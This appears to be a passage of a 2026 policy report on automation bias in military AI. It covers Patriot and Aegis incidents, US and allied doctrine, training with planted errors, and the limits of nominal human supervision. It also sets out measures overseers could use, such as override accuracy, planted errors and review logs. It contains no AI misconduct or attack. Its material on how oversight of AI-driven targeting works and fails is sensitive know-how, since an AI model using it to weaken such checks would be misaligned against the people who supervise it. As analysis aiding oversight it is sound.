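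These differences matter less for comparisons within the experiment. Each cadet saw a randomly chosen description of the adviser, so the description itself probably caused cadets to change more answers when the adviser was described as well tested. Soldiers may well respond similarly to what their army tells them about a new system. If the army exaggerates, a soldier who responds sensibly will trust the system too much.

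Each cadet also worked alone and took no orders. Kahn and colleagues note that an army's procedures could require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, and that researchers could study this with teams in a laboratory. A commander could endorse the AI's wrong answer in half the trials and stay silent in the rest. Comparing the two conditions would show how much harder it is to reject bad advice when it comes with an order. A Patriot battery faced this situation in 2003, when it was told to launch and held fire.

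## What doctrine and training have done

A soldier who doubts a machine may still have to follow an order or a procedure that assumes the machine is right. Armed forces can make that less likely with better rules and training. The main rules call for training, but none seems to require anyone to measure how much soldiers rely on machines afterwards. Most experiments on the training methods have used civilians.

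### What the rules ask for

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, listed "human-machine interaction failures" among the causes of unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision clarified the approval process without adding major new limits.

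The directive also requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in what a weapon can do and how to use it. They must review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. Displays must give "transparent feedback on system status", which the Gettysburg's crew lacked when their IFF failed.

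A service could meet the certification rule by showing that every operator took the course, even if half would still accept a wrong label. The test is stricter for autonomous weapons that need senior approval, because three senior officials must verify before fielding that the weapon's training and displays "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate judgment. But supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks don't need this approval, and the exemption seems to cover Patriot and Aegis.

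The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear how far it covers targeting software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require changing the definition. It also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit operators' judgment.

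The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It is not binding, but states that endorse it agree to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It covers both weapons and software that supports decisions, according to a paper of the same name by Steene and Jenks (2023). Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop the declaration.

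NATO also adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in 2024. A United Nations group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons.

| | Does it bind? | Whom it addresses | Key words | Must anyone measure trust or reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Pentagon | Services, commanders, senior officials | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No |
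| Political Declaration | No | Endorsing states | "mitigate the risk of automation bias" | No |
| UN draft text | No, it is a draft | States | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | No |
| JSP 936 | Yes, within the ministry | Defence staff and project teams | AI "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | No specific measure |
| NATO principles | No, they are policy | Allies and NATO bodies | "minimise any unintended bias" | No |

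The NATO wording that Steene and Jenks quote mainly concerns bias in software and data, rather than an operator's habit of agreeing with the software. The Declaration deals with that habit but doesn't mention the opposite error of rejecting correct advice.

Diplomatic support has also weakened. Just Security reports that the American-led process for carrying out the Declaration stopped after the change of administration in 2025. A separate series of summits on military AI produced a document in February 2026. By the end of that month, 40 states had endorsed it, according to the Singapore institute RSIS (2026). More than 60 had endorsed the previous document.

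### Teaching soldiers where a machine fails

Instructors can collect a system's known errors from tests and other units, explain their causes with examples, then ask trainees to judge cases they haven't seen. The Declaration relies on this method. Steene and Jenks write that understanding a system's capabilities and limits "will also mitigate" the risk of automation bias.

*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) describes experiments in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automated detector. Students who saw the detector make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable, while those who also learned why it might make mistakes trusted it and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Perhaps the explanation made each error look like an exception. Training probably needs to cover how often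 a machine fails and in what conditions, as well as why.

General courses on AI teach less about any particular machine. In *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, Stassis (2026) says a RAND report proposes certificates that Air Force personnel could build up over time. An article in War on the Rocks suggests buying courses from industry, and compares AI with early instrument flying, where the Army Air Corps neglected the training that was available. Such courses may help an officer ask a contractor better questions, but they won't teach a Patriot crew which labels to doubt. In the West Point experiment, knowledge of AI had no detectable effect on who followed wrong advice.

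### Practice with planted errors

Trainees may never see a reliable machine fail unless an instructor arranges it. If a system mislabels one track in 1,000, a trainee who handles 200 tracks has an 82% chance of seeing no errors. The instructor can insert wrong labels without warning, record what the trainee does, and then go through the evidence that would have exposed the error.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of a decision aid. Those who had met rare failures of the aid during training later checked more of the information behind its advice. The result is encouraging, but the study was small and involved no weapons or soldiers. There seems to be no published randomized trial of this kind of training with military crews. Patriot instructors began teaching about the incidents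 of 2003, but crews still made similar errors in later tests.

Planting errors can also make crews too suspicious, so an exam needs surprising labels that are right as well as surprising labels that are wrong. Suppose two crews each judge 20 right labels and 20 wrong ones.

| | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Crew B | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

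Crew A would look better to an instructor who counted only the errors caught, but it also rejects far more correct labels. If 50 of every 1,000 missile labels in service are wrong, then at these rates crew A would accept 5 wrong labels and reject 380 right ones, while crew B would accept 15 and reject about 48. Crew A is better only if firing on a friendly aircraft does more than 33 times as much harm as letting a missile through. The scores are also rough, since a crew that catches 18 of 20 errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 68% to 99%.

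### Drills in querying and overriding

Knowing that a label may be wrong helps a crew little unless they know how to check it. In a drill, the operator reads the label, compares it with data that weren't used to produce it, such as speed or altitude, says aloud whether the two agree, and then works the controls to hold fire or abort. Crews also need to practice using the controls. On the night a Patriot killed Lieutenant White, the director probably meant only to prepare the launchers but released them to fire.

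Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, trained students to expect automation bias before a simulated flying task. The training reduced errors of commission (following wrong automated advice) but not errors of omission (missing a problem the automation didn't flag). If soldiers respond the same way, the training that the Declaration asks for could help a crew reject a wrong missile symbol, but would do little to help staff notice an outdated target when the software gives no warning. A fixed routine may work better for those staff, such as checking a recent image of every target whether or not the software raises an alarm.

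Querying also requires the operator to have some idea of the right answer. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's article *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that the first uses of AI should be narrow so that operators can still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like.

### Releasing authority in stages

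Cropsey's approach could be the first stage of a longer process. The software might first run in the background while people do the work and compare the results. It would then recommend actions, later act with approval, and finally act unless somebody stopped it. A unit would move to the next stage only after the software had performed well enough at the previous one.

When errors are rare, it takes many cases to show that a machine works well enough. If it makes no errors in *n* independent cases, we can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. So 300 cases without an error support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. Those cases must also resemble the ones the machine will face later, and the Pentagon's directive requires further testing after software changes.

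The US Army already gives people authority in stages. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that operators of the Army's larger drones train for at least a year before they fly real missions. Courses for smaller drones last three weeks at one Army school and between two and 15 days in the Marine Corps. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler's sources that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. These training times don't show whether giving authority in stages produces better-calibrated trust, and no published trial with soldiers seems to have tested this.

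### Showing the machine's confidence

A display can help an operator decide when to trust a machine by showing the machine's confidence in each case. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with software that advised on ice building up on the aircraft. Half knew only the software's overall reliability, and half also saw its confidence as it changed. The pilots who saw the changing confidence had fewer ice-related stalls, estimated the software's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

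This is good evidence for the method, but the pilots weren't in combat and no enemy was trying to fool the software. In the CAE study described earlier, 14 military pilots saw confidence scores, but the study's design makes it hard to tell how much the scores helped. The scores also have to be accurate, and a display of scores from the Air Force's "confidently wrong" image model would have misled its users.

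### What the 2026 programmes reward

*Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, September 2026) reports that the Air Force's future plans depend on airmen trusting AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. The pressure to adopt such systems is growing. *US Air Force adopts new Force Design focusing on sensors and autonomy* (Fletcher, 2026) describes a shift towards AI across the service. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials have now set deadlines for it.

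Comfort is a poor goal, because airmen can be comfortable with a bad agent. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, and a campaign to build trust persuades airmen to accept 80% of them instead of 60%, whether they are right or wrong. If the agent is right 95 times, the airmen accept 19 more good recommendations and one more bad one. If it is right 60 times, they accept 12 more good ones and eight more bad ones. Training that calibrated trust would lead them to accept more of the good recommendations and fewer of the bad ones.

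Some of those involved come closer than others to calling for calibrated trust. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said that simulations and exercises will be key to trust between operators and drone wingmen (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Exercises could calibrate that trust if they include the drone's failures. MeriTalk reports that Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, said trust needs leadership, culture and risk management as well as technical transparency. RUSI, a British defence institute, asks for an "appropriate level of trust" and says commanders and operators need training and experience in how to trust.

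Michael Hiatt, technology chief of Epirus, which sells counter-drone weapons, wants people to start in the loop and eventually move out of it. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) quotes him as saying that the challenge is "building that trust". His company would benefit if the Air Force succeeded, and the article gives no error rate at which people should step back.

How an armed force measures trust will influence which kind of trust it gets. War on the Rocks (2025) describes one definition of trustworthiness, set by operators, that "becomes measured by adoption and diffusion", and calls it arguably the only version that matters. This view has some merit, because soldiers who try equipment in the field often find faults that a laboratory misses. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for cheap drones that fail often and visibly,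 but adoption of a system prone to a rare and deadly error could keep rising until the error occurred.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives an example of what goes wrong when an army rewards adoption. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The Shadows launched slowly and couldn't fly in weather that the Apaches could handle, and some units rightly left them behind when they deployed. Yet the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its "dogged commitment" to the pairing. It was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, after announcing the end of the programme.

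### Is undertrust the larger problem?

Steckler's study provides the best support for the view that undertrust does more harm than overtrust, although it sorts barriers to adoption and Steckler doesn't make that claim. In 2006, the Army paired drones with Apaches more flexibly in Iraq. The colonel in command said that missions succeeded up to 95% of the time, compared with 80% when the aircraft worked alone. If those figures are right, an army that didn't pair them this way would fail in up to 15 more missions per 100, and no inquiry would follow because nothing would have visibly gone wrong. Steckler thinks that the Army's culture then kept it from building on that success.

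The study also describes a warship captain who put off installing an AI-based software update during the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training. The delay could be a case of undertrust, but showing that would require knowing how well the update worked. A captain under missile attack may also have been right to wait before changing the ship's software.

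Mackiewicz (2026) argues the opposite in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, worrying about soldiers who trust software more than its tested reliability justifies. Mackiewicz wants people to verify lethal actions and independent boards to investigate failures. The article's list of incidents is weak support. Mackiewicz puts Lavender's false positives at 10–20%, whereas Abraham's sources said about 10%, and blames automated analysis for the 2021 Kabul drone strike, which an Air Force inquiry attributed largely to human confirmation bias and poor communication.

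The Patriot shootdowns show how quickly a crew can act on a wrong label, and whatever the army learns from them comes too late for the people killed. Overtrust is hard to notice when a system is nearly always right, because relying on it keeps working. A force that has pushed its soldiers to adopt a machine may also find it awkward to tell them when to doubt it. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) treats building servicemembers' trust in AI and their ability to use it responsibly as a separate challenge from buying it, and recommends learning from how companies use customer feedback.

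Accident records can't show whether soldiers more often trust machines too much or too little, because undertrust, unlike overtrust, usually leaves no evidence. The more common error probably also differs between machines. Soldiers may trust a reliable supply robot too little and a targeting aid too much, in which case a campaign to raise trust in "AI" would help with the supply robot but worsen overtrust in the targeting aid.

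In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its operational testing office to cut its staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Both supporters and critics of faster adoption have reason to object. Steckler, who supports it, argues that such deep cuts could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using new systems. Without good tests, instructors wouldn't know which failures to teach or how many errors to plant in training. The Air Force could test whether airmen's trust in its planned agents is well calibrated by recording how often they reject planted errors and how often they reject correct work, rather than just counting how many use the agents.

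## Whether human supervision works as a check

Governments often answer worries about military AI by promising that a human will stay in control. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed such a promise in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

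A president who orders a bombing campaign meets the narrower version of the requirement for human supervision even if nobody checks any of the targets. The broader version is also easy to meet, since people were involved when American crews shot down friendly jets in 2003 and 2024.

China's account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention military use. When Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, China's own summary made the same point, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. The governments may also mean different things by control. According to Breaking Defense, China tends to call a weapon autonomous only if nobody oversees it and nobody can shut it off,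 so a drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch wouldn't count. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen agreement will work.

### What a supervisor needs

Human supervision works as a check only if it changes what happens when the machine is wrong. For that, the supervisor needs time, independent information, the authority to refuse, and knowledge of when the machine fails.

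A human supervisor needs enough time to examine the evidence as well as press a button. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive it, and it would not apply to defences that have to react at once. Five seconds would at least give someone a chance to react before the weapon fired, but it is far too short for reading intelligence. Israeli officers described spending about 20 seconds approving each of Lavender's targets, four times the proposed minimum.

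To check a machine's recommendation, a supervisor needs information the machine did not produce, such as a recent photograph or a call to the carrier asking which jets are still in the air. Without it, the supervisor can only judge whether the recommendation looks like earlier ones.

Officers must be able to use their authority to refuse a target in practice. An officer who must justify every rejection in writing, but not approvals, has a reason to approve doubtful targets. The Patriot officers who held fire in 2003 disobeyed a direct order to launch, and few systems should depend on people willing to do that.

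Supervisors also have to know when the machine fails, including any faults it has that day. *Machine Failing* describes the Patriot timing fault at Dhahran. Restarting the computer would have cleared the fault, but the crew would have had to know how long the computer could safely run. ARI wants contractors to list known failure modes before the Pentagon signs a contract. But the House's draft defence bill for 2027 aims to make new AI models available on Pentagon platforms within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find out how they fail at military work.

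### Eight errors a day

Suppose, with invented figures, that a targeting system makes 100 recommendations a day and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 2 of the wrong ones and approves everything else. Of the 98 approved targets, 8 are wrong, or 8.2%, compared with 10% without review.

Suppose the reviewer spent one minute on each recommendation, and that every extra minute has the same one-in-five chance of exposing an error not yet found. If the system makes *N* recommendations, a share *e* of them are wrong, and each gets *t* minutes, then

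errors passed = N × e × 0.8^t.

| Recommendations a day | Time on each | Total review time | Errors caught | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 h 40 min | 2 | 8 |
| 100 | 5 minutes | 8 h 20 min | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 16 h 40 min | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 1 minute | 8 h 20 min | 10 | 40 |
| 500 | 12 seconds | 1 h 40 min | 2.2 | 47.8 |

Spending five minutes on each recommendation would cut the errors that get through from 8 to about 3, but it would take a full working day. If commanders ask for 500 targets and add no review time, the reviewer still catches about two errors a day, and about 48 get through.

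More time helps only with errors the reviewer can see. If 4 of the 10 errors come from outdated records that nothing in the file contradicts, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each recommendation will still miss 4.6 errors, rather than 1.1.

The catch rate alone doesn't show that the reviewer has any skill. Someone who rejected 20 of the 100 recommendations at random would also, on average, stop 2 of the 10 wrong ones and throw away 18 right ones, so 10% of the approved recommendations would still be wrong.

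A very suspicious reviewer might catch 8 errors but reject 27 of the 90 right recommendations. This reviewer catches 6 more errors than the first one and rejects 27 more right recommendations. The added suspicion is worthwhile if approving a wrong target does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is usually true for a building that will still be there tomorrow, because someone can review the rejected target again, whereas a crew that rejects a correct missile warning doesn't get another chance to review it.

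### When the supervisor takes the blame

Critics argue that supervision is often nominal because designers give people a job they do badly. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told Breaking Defense it was unreasonable to expect someone to do nothing 99% of the time "and then leap in". Igor Cherepinsky, who ran autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, said designers who get stuck "just hand the control back to the human being", who may have no chance of succeeding.

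Partly automated cars provide a large-scale test of human supervision. Kahn and colleagues' CSET study describes how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, missed his exits while trying the company's Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls. American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla added more alerts to two million cars, and within months the regulators were investigating that update too. These crashes don't give a failure rate, since nobody counts the times a driver took over and nothing happened. But they make it hard to believe that telling people to pay attention is enough.

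Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) how the nearest operator tends to absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, even if that person had little control over it. In her account, this protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in a confusing situation for which they had little practice.

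Britain's Post Office scandal fits the argument even better, although it involved no AI. Faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Kahn and colleagues note that users of the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was wrong.

The military cases fit this pattern less closely. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, but the director did not receive one. Investigators believed the Gettysburg's captain could have reduced the faults that misled his crew.

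Elish's argument is about blame and doesn't show how often supervisors miss errors, but it explains why an organisation might keep a supervisor who can't catch errors. Commanders and manufacturers then have somebody else to hold responsible. Investigators could test whether the blame is fair by putting ten other trained crews through the same events in a simulator, with the same displays and amount of time. If eight of them also fired, the problem would be mostly in the job, whereas if only one did, investigators would have more reason to question the original crew's judgment.

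### The replies

People can catch errors. A Patriot battery spared the second F/A-18 in 2003, and the West Point cadets resisted most wrong advice, so ARI's paper goes too far in saying that supervision by a person on the loop "collapses under realistic operational conditions". But the battery had time to check, and the cadets had made up their own minds before the AI answered. A nominal supervisor has neither advantage. Catching an error also isn't enough if nobody acts on the correction, as happened with the analyst's 2019 note about Minab.

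Another reply is that automation can be safer than a tired or frightened crew. Auto-GCAS saves pilots who are unconscious, and the Vincennes's radar measured the airliner's altitude correctly when the crew got it wrong. A reviewer can also make a good system worse. For example, a reviewer might catch 20% of wrong recommendations and mistakenly reject 5% of right ones. If the system is wrong 10 times in 100, the reviewer rejects 4.5 right recommendations to stop 2 errors. If it is wrong once in 100, the reviewer rejects about 5 right ones to stop 0.2 errors, or about 25 for every error stopped. The same reviewer becomes much less useful as the system improves, and may also get worse at the job, since people tend to make more automation-bias errors with systems that are nearly always right.

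This is a good argument for removing a poor reviewer from a system with a known error rate, but it is weak when nobody outside the armed forces knows that rate or when the machine is about to be used somewhere new.

Some attacks also leave too little time for a person to approve every shot. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and a crew needs ten seconds to check each one, the crew can check only six. Jamming can also prevent approval by cutting the link to the operator. ARI considers this the strongest military case for autonomy, but adds that a human fail-safe is missing when an unintended attack is most likely.

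In these cases, most of the useful supervision has to happen before anyone switches on an automatic mode. A commander can check that IFF is working and that no friendly aircraft are due, and can limit the area and the hours in which the weapon may fire. The commander may have minutes or hours to make that decision, but it goes out of date, so somebody has to repeat the check whenever the traffic or the equipment changes.

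### What an overseer could measure

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, or how often people reject the machine's recommendations. It is 100% minus the agreement rate from the first section, so it has the same weakness. In the example above, the reviewer who rejected only 2 wrong recommendations had an override rate of 2%, and the one who rejected at random had a rate of 20%. An inspector who took a high rate as a sign of vigilance would wrongly judge the random reviewer to be the better one.

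The inspector also needs to know how many of the overrides were right. A separate team with more time and other sources could re-examine a random sample of decisions. The sample should include rejected recommendations as well as approved ones, or it will miss the mistakes caused by undertrust. It also has to be large enough to catch errors. With 8 errors among 98 approved targets, a random check of ten would miss all eight about 41% of the time.

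Planting errors is a more direct way to measure what share of the machine's mistakes reviewers catch. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 4 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 44%; catching 40 of 200 narrows the range to about 15–26%. Planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones, and on a live target list they need a separate lock that stops anyone from striking them. Planting them in exercises is safer, though reviewers may be more alert then than on an ordinary night shift.

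Logs can record how long a reviewer had each file open and what else the reviewer looked at. These records are stronger evidence that a check was poor than that it was good. A reviewer who opened 30 pages of intelligence for only 20 seconds can't have read them all, but a reviewer who left a file open for ten minutes may not have read it either.

Overseers also need sailors and soldiers to report faults and near misses without expecting to be punished for it. On the Gettysburg, the watch team might have learned from such reports that the lack of an IFF response meant very little. After a serious incident, somebody outside the chain of command should investigate, because the commanders who set the pace and cut back on checks may have helped cause it. The National Transportation Safety Board does this for American civil aviation and publishes its findings.

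### What the law requires in 2026

The US defence act for 2026 now requires some related work. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reviews its many AI provisions. LawAI, a legal research institute, highlights a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing the models that the Pentagon uses. According to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the act also includes a security framework that covers incident reporting and risks such as tampering and theft. The reporting rules may not apply when an officer approves a wrong target, because that may not count as a security incident.

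The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* goes further. It would require prompt reports when an AI system causes unintended harm, leaves its approved limits or badly degrades a mission. It would also require reports of events, including near misses, that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The draft would protect people who report in good faith from retaliation. For the most serious problems, the Pentagon would have to confirm that the fixes were in place before using the system again.

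The House version would also extend the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to software that helps plan missions and select targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." Systems like Maven would have to involve humans and be auditable, though the Pentagon would write the details.

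The Senate committee's version is more specific, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, give operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to assess whether using AI erodes soldiers' essential skills. This matters because a reviewer who can no longer do the task will struggle to judge the machine's answer. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

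| Measure | 2026 act | House draft for 2027 | Senate committee draft for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rates and their accuracy | No known duty | No explicit duty | No explicit duty |
| Planted errors | No known duty | No explicit duty | No explicit duty |
| Logs | No known duty to log review time | "Auditability", not defined in the summary | Records of target selection, not of review time |
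| Fault and near-miss reports | Incident reporting, for security | Yes | Yes, in a central repository |
| Investigation outside the Pentagon | No known duty | No, an official inside it runs the programme | No explicit duty |

The House had passed its bill by late July (Ioanes, 2026, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*). Liang thought the Senate's AI rules faced an uncertain path, and Congress does not seem to have agreed on a final text. Advocates have kept pressing for safeguards in the act, including the Center for American Progress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. In a June letter to both armed services committees, ARI (2026) wrote that no operator should be "reduced to rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations".

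Other legislatures provide little that could serve as a model. The European Union's AI Act has a provision on making supervisors of high-risk systems aware of automation bias, but the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. No armed force seems to publish how often reviewers override its targeting software, how often they catch its errors, or how long each review takes.

The House draft would make some figures public by requiring the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031 with the number of incidents and the main trends. The draft doesn't ask for the total number of recommendations the systems made, so readers couldn't work out from the report how often incidents happen. Forty incidents would be 1% of 4,000 recommendations but only 0.01% of 400,000. The draft's definition of an incident also covers only what the AI does, so the count would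 leave out cases where a crew switched off a working system and then needed it.
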